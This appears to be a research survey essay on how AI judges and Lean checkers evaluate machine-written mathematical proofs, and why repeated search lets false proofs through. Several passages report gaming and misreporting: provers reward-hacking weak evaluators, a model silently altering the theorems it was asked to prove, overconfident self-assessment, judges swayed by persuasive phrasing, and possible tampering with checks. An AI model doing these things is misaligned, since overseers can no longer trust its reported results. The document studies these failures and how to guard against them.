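Without further help, the models agreed with the human verdict on 66.2% of the prose proofs. Always giving the most common grade would have scored 39.4%. The models marked down 28.4% of the correct proofs. False positives made up 7.1% of all verdicts, or about 12% of the verdicts on proofs that were not correct.

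Sorani and colleagues then tested a pipeline that prepares material for the judge:

1. A program runs the submitted code and records whether it works.
2. A model summarizes the prose proof and lists its problems. Separately, without seeing the prose, a model does the same for the code.
3. A model compares the two summaries and lists conflicts between them.
4. The judge receives the reports along with the submission and gives its verdict.

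On prose proofs, the pipeline cut false positives from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts. Luna's fell the most, by a factor of 2.5. But the models now marked down 35.8% of the correct proofs, and their agreement with the human verdicts fell slightly for all three, to 63.3% overall. These figures imply that when the models called a proof correct, they were right about 80% of the time without the pipeline and 84% with it.

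The pipeline mostly made the judges stricter and did little to help them tell good proofs from bad, possibly because the summaries contain a section for "issues". A judge that starts with a list of alleged faults may be more likely to find fault, but this is a guess, since Sorani and colleagues did not test the parts of the pipeline separately. The results were better for code, where false positives fell from 23.6% to 11.7% and agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

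The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. One person graded each part of a submission, and the reviewers consulted AI summaries and used OpenAI's Codex to help with checking. Some of the models' apparent accuracy could therefore come from reviewers and models relying on similar AI readings.

Price per word is also a poor guide to the price of a verdict. Without the pipeline, Sonnet agreed with the human reviewers on 73.7% of prose proofs, Haiku on 65.7% and Luna on 59.1%. Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, used about 351 million tokens (the word fragments companies charge for) on its verdicts, while Sonnet used 93 million. A small model may save little money if it uses almost four times as many tokens and its verdicts are less reliable.

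### When the wrong proofs are plausible

Judges do much worse on errors that are hard to see. Kong and colleagues collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level and had experts with PhD-level training mark the errors. They chose proofs on which Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, reached different judgments across repeated readings, and dropped the obvious cases.

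On these proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, did almost as well, at 78% and 29%. Intern-S2-Preview and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 95% of the valid proofs but also 61% of the invalid ones. A model could be large or good at writing proofs and still judge them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the best of the 11 models at writing proofs, but it accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, more than any other model.

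These rates are higher than one would expect on an ordinary mixture of proofs, and the selection method probably disadvantages Intern-S2-Preview in particular. But a search loop also selects proofs, and any error left in a candidate after several rounds of criticism is likely to be hard for a model to detect.

The models also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. When Kong and colleagues also required a judge to identify the actual error, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12 percentage points. This matters more in a loop, where the prover uses the evaluator's reasons to revise the proof.

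Training can make a cheap judge much better. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus 1,200 repaired proofs to keep it from learning to reject everything. When a proof passed only if all eight readings accepted it, the model scored 82.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest effort on the same held-out proofs. The training proofs were attempts at the benchmark's own problems, so the model might do less well on unfamiliar mathematics. This is still the best evidence that a small model could do the evaluator's job, provided someone first pays experts to label proofs.

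Untrained small models have a worse record. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested Grok-4.1-Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge proofs while building a benchmark of proof quality. It rejected all three because their verdicts were either too inaccurate or biased towards the work of certain models. Stronger judges would have cost too much. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges were wrong answers that they accepted.

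Some judges are too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the automatic judges that supply rewards in training. One language model it covers passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a small model built for scoring passed only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 of the correct proofs it read and invented an error in each. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore test it on correct proofs as well as wrong ones.

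Overall accuracy can hide both problems. On one human-graded set of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that did no mathematics. It answered "incorrect" if the problem contained the word "triangle", "correct" if the text contained a line of three hyphens, and "incorrect" otherwise. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, because models tended to fail at geometry and the better provers happened to separate sections with hyphens. They also asked GPT-5 to judge 48 incorrect proofs of two very hard olympiad problems, written by a much weaker model, and it accepted seven. Taking a vote over five readings did not fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison.

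### Grading olympiad proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors more closely. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted mistakes that should lower the grade by a known number of points. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. Two experts graded each one, and their grades differed by 0.62 points on average.

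Twenty models then graded solutions, and most of the models did so both with and without an official solution and marking scheme. The table gives the average size of each model's error in points, with its average bias in brackets. A plus means the model was too generous.

| Model | With marking scheme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 1.38 (−0.6) | 2.15 (−1.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 2.36 (+2.1) | 2.78 (−2.5) |
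| GPT-5 | 1.51 (+1.0) | 1.66 (−0.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.62 (+1.4) | 2.06 (+1.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1.92 (+1.5) | 1.77 (−0.1) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.28 (+1.9) | 1.70 (−0.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.07 (+2.9) | 2.44 (+1.0) |
| GPT-4o | 3.10 (+3.1) | 2.14 (+0.8) |

With the marking scheme, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o did about as badly as a grader who gives everyone full marks. Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lighter model in its family, was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 when it reasoned and far less accurate when it didn't.

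Several smaller models did better without the marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that small graders match a proof superficially to each line of the scheme and award most of the points. The right-hand column, which shows results without the scheme, is also the one that applies to open problems. In that column, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3.5-27B were almost as accurate as GPT-5, which is encouraging for the use of a cheap evaluator, but all three fell well short of the experts. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance, the experts scored 0.76 with each other, and no model scored above 0.53 without the scheme.

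Repeated grading helped a little, but not when a model made the same mistake every time. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge how fair each argument was. For Qwen3.5-27B, this method's agreement with the experts was 0.57, compared with at most 0.41 for majority voting. Advocacy can evidently help a judge when the model argues for every possible grade, whereas a promoter argues only for acceptance. However, the method needs a reference solution, so it can't yet help with open problems.

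A loop also revises each proof in response to its judge, and the revisions may satisfy the judge without repairing the mathematics. There is slight evidence of this in the procedure Ospanov and colleagues use to mass-produce flawed proofs. A model plants errors to match a target grade, then criticizes and revises the proof until it has accepted it twice in a row. Experts graded ten proofs from each version of the procedure. The typical gap between the target and the experts' grade was 0.71 points when the model had up to five rounds, and 1.14 points when the limit was seven or nine. More rounds with the same critic did not bring the experts' grades closer to the target, though a sample of ten proofs per version could easily mislead.

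ProofCouncil's trouble with a critic that remembered earlier rounds suggests the same thing. Testing this properly would require experts to grade the candidates from every round, to see whether the judge's approval rises faster than the proofs improve.

### When the judge shares the prover's blind spots

Many loops use the prover's own model as the judge. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT models had up to three attempts at each conjecture, and an attempt typically cost between 41 cents and $1.71. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. Each result then went to a new instance of the model that had produced it for review, and 84% passed.

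Jenne and colleagues warn against counting these results as about 105 solved conjectures, because no expert checked them and the two instances may make the same mathematical errors. All 17 results from the last attempt, by GPT-6 Astra Pro, passed review by the same model. We can't tell from the pass rate alone whether the stronger model made fewer mistakes or made mistakes that were harder for it to detect.

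A little arithmetic shows why shared errors weaken a pass. Suppose a judge passes 30% of wrong proofs. If repeated readings made independent mistakes, a wrong proof would survive eight of them less than 0.01% of the time. Now suppose instead that a fraction $b$ of the wrong proofs contain an error the model never recognizes, and that it passes each of the others with probability $q$ per reading. The chance that a wrong proof survives $n$ readings is

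$$b + (1-b)\,q^n.$$

With $b = 0.2$ and $q = 0.125$, 30% of wrong proofs pass one reading and 20% pass all eight of eight readings, and more readings can't bring the figure below 20%. These numbers are invented, but any error that the model reliably misses will limit repeated readings in the same way.

Feng and colleagues noticed that a model judges its own proof better without seeing the reasoning behind it, so a fresh instance of the model is still worth using. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, the reviewers rejected 20 of the 125 results. A fresh instance can catch slips and bluffs in this way, but it has the same training, so it will probably accept the same false lemma or misreading of a question.

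In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) used GPT-5 both to write proofs and to check them. Their loop appeared to settle almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. The protocol also required a Lean proof and a human check of its statement, but these steps took longer than expected. Le Duc and Liberti added a notice to the paper telling readers not to accept any of the proofs as correct yet.

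A model may be worse at judging its own proofs than another model would be. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes self-verification from "intra-family" verification, where the judge is a larger or smaller model from the prover's family, and "cross-family" verification, where it is from a different family. The clearest evidence of a problem with self-verification comes from outside mathematics. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged all the wrong answers. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the other models' errors, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general.

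The evidence from mathematics is less clear. *Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three models judged individual steps of hard solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding its own errors than the other models' errors, as the shared-error theory predicts. But GPT-5 was also worst at finding Gemini's errors, and was better at finding its own. All three models caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, most easily. Sonnet marked almost everything as correct and failed to find the stronger models' errors, although it came from a different company.

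When a cheap model judges an expensive one, choosing the judge from another family may remove some shared blind spots, but a weaker judge also brings its own. Adding more judges also has limits. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same error correlation $\rho$, the usual formula values $n$ votes at $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so two effective votes out of nine would mean a correlation of about 0.44. If it can follow the proof, a judge from another family is probably a better use of money than a ninth reading by the same model.

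### False theorems and persuasive wording

The way a claim is presented can also mislead a judge. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to accept what its user asserts. *BrokenMath* (2025) measured it in mathematics by asking models to prove false but plausible versions of theorems from advanced competitions. A model had produced these versions and an expert had checked them. Models were more likely to go along with a false theorem when they struggled with the original problem. Several remedies reduced the tendency, but none removed it. An evaluator of open problems works under the same conditions, since the mathematics is hard and the text it reads asserts that the theorem is true.

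The best models have improved since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a regular test made from claims that recent papers have refuted. In one question, the model must try to prove that a certain kind of finite group exists, when it doesn't. On the questions from August 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, sometimes did. These results don't show that judges no longer have the problem, because BrokenArXiv tests provers and a cheap judge will usually be weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol.

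However, the same idea would be a good way to audit an evaluator. Someone could add plausible "proofs" of statements known to be false to the real candidates. If the evaluator passed any of these, anyone could tell it had made an error without reading the proof.

Judges also respond to tone. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judges on solutions to problems from six mathematical benchmarks, using several persuasion techniques in the solutions. All 14 were susceptible and often gave wrong solutions higher scores as a result. Asking a judge to compare two solutions did not prevent this, and special instructions only partly helped.

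*Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which a single symbol, or a stock phrase used to open a chain of reasoning, was enough to win some judges' approval. With these tricks, Llama-3-70B passed 80.6% of wrong answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. These are older models, and larger judges were not reliably safer. The risk is greater when a prover learns from a judge's verdicts, because it may learn which phrases win approval.

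Provers already write in a way that could exploit this weakness. For example, An and colleagues kept finding the word "clearly" in the places a judge most needs to check. One precaution is to remove such language before the verdict. In the pipeline built by Sorani and colleagues, the instructions for the summaries forbid "subjective, qualitative, promotional, or flowery language" and ask for only concrete facts. Their experiment can't show how much that rule contributed, but it takes almost no effort to add.

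## Why repeated search lets through more false proofs

Readers of a loop's announcements need to know its *precision*, the share of passed proofs that are correct. Precision differs from the evaluator's error rate. An evaluator that passes only 5% of wrong proofs can still have a precision of 6%, because wrong candidates usually far outnumber correct ones and a persistent search keeps producing more of them.

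### From error rates to precision

Three numbers determine precision. The base rate $p$ is the share of candidates that are correct before any evaluation, $t$ is the share of correct candidates that pass, and $f$ is the share of wrong candidates that pass. Correct proofs that pass make up $pt$ of all candidates, and wrong proofs that pass make up $(1-p)f$, so the precision is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

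The same result is easier to use as odds. The odds that a passed proof is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

If a check passes 90% of correct proofs ($t = 0.9$) and 5% of incorrect ones ($f = 0.05$), a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 18. When half the candidates are correct, a passed proof is about 95% likely to be correct. When only one in a hundred is correct, a pass raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, so a passed proof is only about 15% likely to be correct.

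John Ioannidis made this argument about medicine in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), where a study's statistical power corresponds to $t$ and its significance level to $f$. He concluded that the more teams study a question, the less likely any one team's positive finding is to be true. Each new attempt in a proof search is like another team. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) added that replication makes a finding more credible, but that attempts to replicate often fail. It cites a survey in which only six of 166 repeatedly studied links between genes and diseases replicated consistently.

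### What twenty attempts do

As an invented example, suppose a loop works through 1,000 open problems. The prover can solve only 50 of them, and each attempt at one of those has a 20% chance of being correct. Attempts at the other 950 are always wrong. The evaluator has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, which is better than the cheap judges did on the Ramanujan Challenge proofs.

With one attempt per problem:

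- The prover writes 50 × 0.2 = 10 correct proofs, and 9 of them pass.
- The other 990 candidates are wrong, and about 49.5 of them pass.
- About 58 proofs pass, and 15% of them are correct.

Now let the loop make up to 20 attempts at each problem and stop at the first pass:

- For each of the 950 problems out of reach, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. About 609 of them end with a wrong proof that passed.
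- Each attempt at a problem within reach gives a correct proof that passes with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong one that passes with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The chance of some pass within 20 attempts is $1 - 0.78^{20}$, or 99%. Of these passes, 0.18/0.22 = 82% are correct, which gives about 41 correct proofs.
- About 659 proofs pass, and 6% of them are correct.

The extra attempts add about 32 correct proofs and about 569 wrong ones. The table extends the example and compares its evaluator with one whose false positive rate is 0.001, which might be possible when a computer checks every step.

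| Attempts allowed | Passed, with f = 0.05 | Correct | Passed, with f = 0.001 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 15% | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 250 | 12% | 36 | 87% |
| 20 | 659 | 6% | 68 | 72% |
| 100 | 994 | 4% | 140 | 35% |

A better evaluator delays the decline but doesn't stop it. The reason becomes clearer from a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives for a single problem. Let $a$ be the chance that an attempt yields a correct proof that passes, and $s$ the chance that it yields any pass. After up to $N$ attempts, the probability of ending with a correct proof is

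$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The first factor, $a/s$, is the precision on that problem and doesn't depend on $N$. The second is the chance that something passes. In the example, precision is 82% for every problem within reach and zero for every other problem. Precision across the whole list falls with repeated attempts because solvable problems tend to get a passing proof early and leave the search, while unsolvable ones stay until a false proof passes. Of the proofs that pass on the first attempt, 15% are correct, compared with 3% on the tenth and less than 0.5% on the twentieth.

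*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in answers sampled for training models in mathematics. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure from an automatic verifier, then had people recheck a sample of the passed answers. The reviewers found that 28% were wrong at two attempts, 35% at three or four, and 49% at five to eight. Two language models did the same recheck and put the last figure at 24% and 13%. A loop that relied on another model to audit its passes could therefore badly underestimate how many are wrong.

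An announcement of a passed proof should therefore give the number of attempts, since it is evidence about whether the proof is correct. Stopping early can also be worthwhile even when computation is free. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests, and gave 1 point for a correct program and a penalty for a faulty one that passed. With realistic penalties, the best limit was often below 10 attempts, and for some weak models it was zero. The same reasoning applies to proofs. If publishing requires 90% confidence, only proofs that pass on the first attempt in the example meet that standard, and only narrowly, even with $f = 0.001$. Of the proofs that pass on the second attempt, 88% are correct.

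### When errors are not independent

The example assumes that every wrong proof has a fresh 5% chance of passing. In practice, a prover may write much the same wrong proof each time, and an evaluator that rejected it once will probably reject it again. In the extreme case, the evaluator always passes wrong proofs for 5% of problems and never passes them for the rest. Further attempts at unsolvable problems then let through no more false proofs. After 20 attempts per problem, about 97 proofs pass and 49% of them are correct, rather than the 6% in the example.

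A real loop falls somewhere between these cases, and its design affects where. Mixing approaches or provers produces more varied mistakes as well as more varied ideas, which gives the search more chances to make a mistake that the evaluator can't detect. Variety is still worth having if it lets the loop solve more problems, but it makes a low false positive rate more important.

Dependence has the opposite effect when the loop asks for several verdicts on the same proof. Iyengar used answers from an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with verdicts from eight language models. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. As a proportion, wrong answers gained more.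 Voting lowers the precision that a long search approaches on a problem whenever this happens, that is, when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

where $F_k$ and $T_k$ are the shares of wrong and correct answers that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts. On difficult science questions the wrong answers fooled fewer judges, and nine verdicts helped. A designer therefore can't assume that extra votes will improve precision.

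### When the prover adapts to the evaluator

The false positive rate also depends on the prover. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems with a fixed set of tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Someone who upgrades the prover in a loop and keeps the old evaluator should measure the evaluator's error rate again.

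The rate can rise further when the prover learns from the evaluator's verdicts. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to score its answers against a checklist. Three stronger models that had no part in the training then checked the scores. The team counted how many of the model's newly credited checklist items all three checkers rejected.

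When the cheap GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When the more expensive GPT-OSS-120B did the scoring, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. One common error was giving credit for a claim the answer never stated. An evaluator that makes this error with proofs will give credit for steps the proof leaves out.

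These results come from outside mathematics, and a bad evaluator doesn't always have this effect. The dangerous errors are those that reward something the prover can easily do more of. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, a task in which a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. One faulty scorer couldn't detect irrelevant reasons, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its score ended at 0.94, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against a language-model judge did no harm, because that judge still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

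A model trained to write proofs can learn to change the theorem it was asked to prove. *GAR* (2025) describes training a model to write Lean proofs. Without a penalty for altering the theorem, the model learned to simplify it, and by the fourth step of training it had modified 74% of the statements at least once. With the penalty, the rate stayed below 40%. A model can also be overconfident in its proofs. The prover in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained on scores from a verifier model, and when asked to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier disagreed. Its developers responded by also rewarding accurate self-assessment.

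The evaluator's preferences can shape a prover's work even when the prover isn't being trained, because the loop revises each proof in response to objections. An and colleagues count even the unannounced changes that models make to a problem as reward hacking. If the evaluator's influence doubled $f$ to 0.10 in the invented example, about 884 proofs would pass after 20 attempts, and 4% of those would be correct.

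Occasional outside checks can counter this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward from a faulty verifier rose while its correctness fell, and corrections based on selective audits reversed the trend. In a proof loop, experts would read some of the proofs that passed, and their verdicts would be used to correct the evaluator before the prover had learned too much from the evaluator's mistakes.

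### Ranking by importance

A promoter has good reason to lead with the most important results, but these are often the least likely to be true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of candidate proofs are correct for obscure problems and 0.1% for famous ones. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a proof that passes has a 27% chance of being correct if the problem is obscure and less than a 2% chance if it is famous. To raise the chance for famous problems to 50%, $f$ would have to be about 0.0009.

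The available success rates are consistent with this. The best model solved 3% of the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen for their importance, while Google DeepMind's agents settled 9% of the less famous OEIS conjectures. According to *OEIS Open*, most of these conjectures have probably had little attention, and for 47% of them, the number sequence's entry has no links or references. The models and budgets also differed, so importance alone doesn't explain the gap.

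The share of candidate proofs that are correct also rises as provers improve, and famous problems attract readers who may find an error quickly. But if a loop publishes automatically, they will find it only after the announcement. A loop could rank results by the strength of the checks they have passed, or require stronger checks for famous problems.

### The Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems

The most detailed public record of such a search comes from the team that built Aletheia. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran it on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, using an AI verifier that read prose and then human evaluation. The numbers fell at each stage:

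1. The verifier passed answers to 212 of the 700 problems.
2. A first round of human checking reduced these to 27.
3. Further evaluation left 13 that were correct and addressed the intended question.
4. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five apparently new ones.

Of the 212 answers, 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were flawed and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question in the sense Erdős intended.

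The invented example also ended near 6%, but only by coincidence. Its errors include only mathematically wrong proofs, not correct proofs of unintended statements. On mathematical correctness alone, Aletheia's verifier did about five times better than the invented one.

These figures aren't enough to calculate the verifier's false positive rate, because they don't include how many drafts it rejected. It passed a flawed answer for 137 of 700 problems, or about 20%. If it had judged five independent wrong drafts of each problem, a false positive rate of about 4% per draft would have produced that result. The main point on which the theory and the study agree is that most of the proofs a fairly good verifier passes can still be flawed when few of the candidates are correct.

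*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating the figure of 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since the 13 include the eight problems with earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues lowered the count of new solutions to five after reclassifying problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) now counts four.

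Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. An extreme case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* is problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026. It turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On harder problems, a smaller share of candidate proofs would probably be correct, so the same verifier would have lower precision.

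### Spending scarce expert checks

People had to read about 15 gradable answers from the Gemini study for each one that was correct and on topic. In general, the number of expert readings per correct proof is the reciprocal of the precision. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, write this cost in a form equivalent to

$$1+\frac{(1-p)f}{pt}.$$

The 1 is the correct proof, and the fraction is the number of wrong proofs that experts read along with it. In the invented example, experts read about 6.5 proofs for each correct one with one attempt per problem, and 16 with up to 20 attempts.

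Nie and colleagues argue that a filter that screens proofs for experts should first limit the share of correct proofs it rejects, for example to 5%, and then reject as many wrong ones as it can. They call this *one-sided verification*. It makes sense when correct proofs are rare and an expert reads everything that passes. A loop that publishes without an expert should instead put a strict limit on false positives first, even if it rejects some correct proofs as a result.

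The OSVerify method separates finding an error from confirming it. A model divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in each, with the full proof still available. A validator then considers each alleged error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times per error, and the method rejects the proof if any one error gets enough "serious" votes. The idea is that checking a specific alleged error is easier than deciding whether a long proof contains any mistake.

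The cost formula comes from a short derivation, while the evidence for OSVerify comes from experiments. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected, with a 5% limit on the share of correct proofs rejected. "Voting" means 16 verdicts on the whole proof.

| Proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% | 90% |
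| Hard2Verify | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Increasing the number of verdicts from 16 to 64 didn't close the gap on the Putnam proofs, where voting's rejection rate stayed at about 40%. This is a problem for simple models of verification such as the one in *NOVA* (2026), where false positives fall steadily as a loop puts more effort into each check. The model's rule for when to increase that effort is still sensible. It applies when wrong candidates are plentiful, the evaluator is lenient, or few new correct results remain to be found. But the extra effort has to go into a different kind of check, because more of the same verdicts may add nothing.

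The First Proof results are the most relevant to research, and there 38% of the wrong proofs passed even with the trained validator. More than a third of the proofs in that test were correct, a much higher share than in a search on open problems. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of the proofs were correct, experts would have to read about 40 proofs to find each correct one, compared with about 68 under voting. That would save experts a lot of time, but nearly all the proofs that passed would still be wrong.

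Nie and colleagues chose the cutoffs behind these figures using the same proofs they tested on, which favors all the methods. In a fairer test on Putnam problems, they set the cutoff using 100 other correct proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting rejected no proofs. Setting a cutoff for open problems would also require proofs already known to be correct, ideally ones that resemble the new candidates.

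With stronger models, OSVerify also found errors in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the errors, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years, OSVerify found a mistake that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

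## What a proof checker settles and what it leaves open

When a Lean proof is required, a wrong proof has practically no chance of passing, however many attempts the prover makes. An announcement can still be false if the formal statement Lean checked doesn't match the original question.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Programmers use types to sort data into kinds, such as numbers and text, so that a computer can reject a program that tries to divide a word by three. Similarly, Lean's kernel checks each piece of a proof object and rejects the object if any piece has the wrong type. The check is the same wherever the proof came from, so a language model can find the proof by guesswork.

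Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, starts with a very small theorem:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement comes after the first colon and the proof after `by`. Lean would accept the placeholder `sorry` with only a warning, even if the theorem were 2 = 3. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl` completes the proof by having the kernel confirm that the two sides are the same.

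A Lean file can compile without proving its theorems. The usual test is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem relies on. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) says a finished proof should rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same. The list will have an extra entry if the proof depends on an assumption the prover declared itself or on a `sorry`, which is a placeholder for a missing proof, even if the `sorry` is in a lemma from another file.

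A model that can run commands could also tamper with the checking. *OEIS Open* guards against this with three isolated environments. The model works in the first, the second compiles its proof, and the third compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement and replays every step through a fresh kernel. The comparison covers definitions too, because a model could otherwise make the conjecture trivially true by redefining a word in it.

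Most definitions come from Mathlib, which contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The kernel has checked the theorems, but it can't check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean by the word, so people have to read the definitions.

### Proving the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a misformalization in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as follows: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

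$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all natural numbers can look right and compile, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove this statement, but a prover that may settle a conjecture either way could disprove it in one line and appear to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

Erdős problem 123 has the same kind of gap. In Lean, the only difference between the literal question and the version Star Fleet Math proved is that the literal question has `1 ≤ a` instead of `1 < a`, and likewise for $b$ and $c$. A prover could submit the trivial case `a = b = c = 1` as a disproof, and Lean would accept it. Someone could then announce, with a Lean certificate, that AI had settled a problem with a $250 prize.

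When a prover searches a long list of formal statements, misformalized ones can make up a larger share of its results than of the list, because they are often easier to settle than correct ones. As an invented example, suppose 2% of the statements on a list are misformalized. If the prover settles 80% of those and 5% of the others, about a quarter of its results will be about misformalized statements.

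There is little evidence on how often misformalization happens. *OEIS Open* reports that Tsoukalas and colleagues had a person review all 44 conjectures their system resolved, and that the review found no misformalizations. But if 5% of such results were misformalized, a review of 44 would still find none about one time in ten. These conjectures are also relatively easy to formalize correctly, since they generally involve only integers and elementary operations.

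Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147 of the same 492 statements, so at least 103 of its results fell outside that review. *OEIS Open* did not recheck the statements and says some are likely misformalized. A second checking tool failed to confirm five of the 147 results, and the Lean statements for those five had an unusual defect. These failures don't necessarily mean the five were misformalized, but they do show that a proof checker's results need to be checked with a second tool.

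A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the announcement claims. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying integers. Five of its ten projects were labelled "Proved", but only three of these had proved the full claim. The other two had proved special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open target and produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but it did not prove the target. Advertising 21 verified theorems would still have been truthful. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

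A cheap evaluator may not compare the statements reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a project that matches papers with Lean code. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that the code had formalized a claim, the Lean version was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the claims that the code had formalized. Used as a filter, Flash would let some weakened theorems through to the promoter, while Sol would hold back almost half of the correctly formalized ones.

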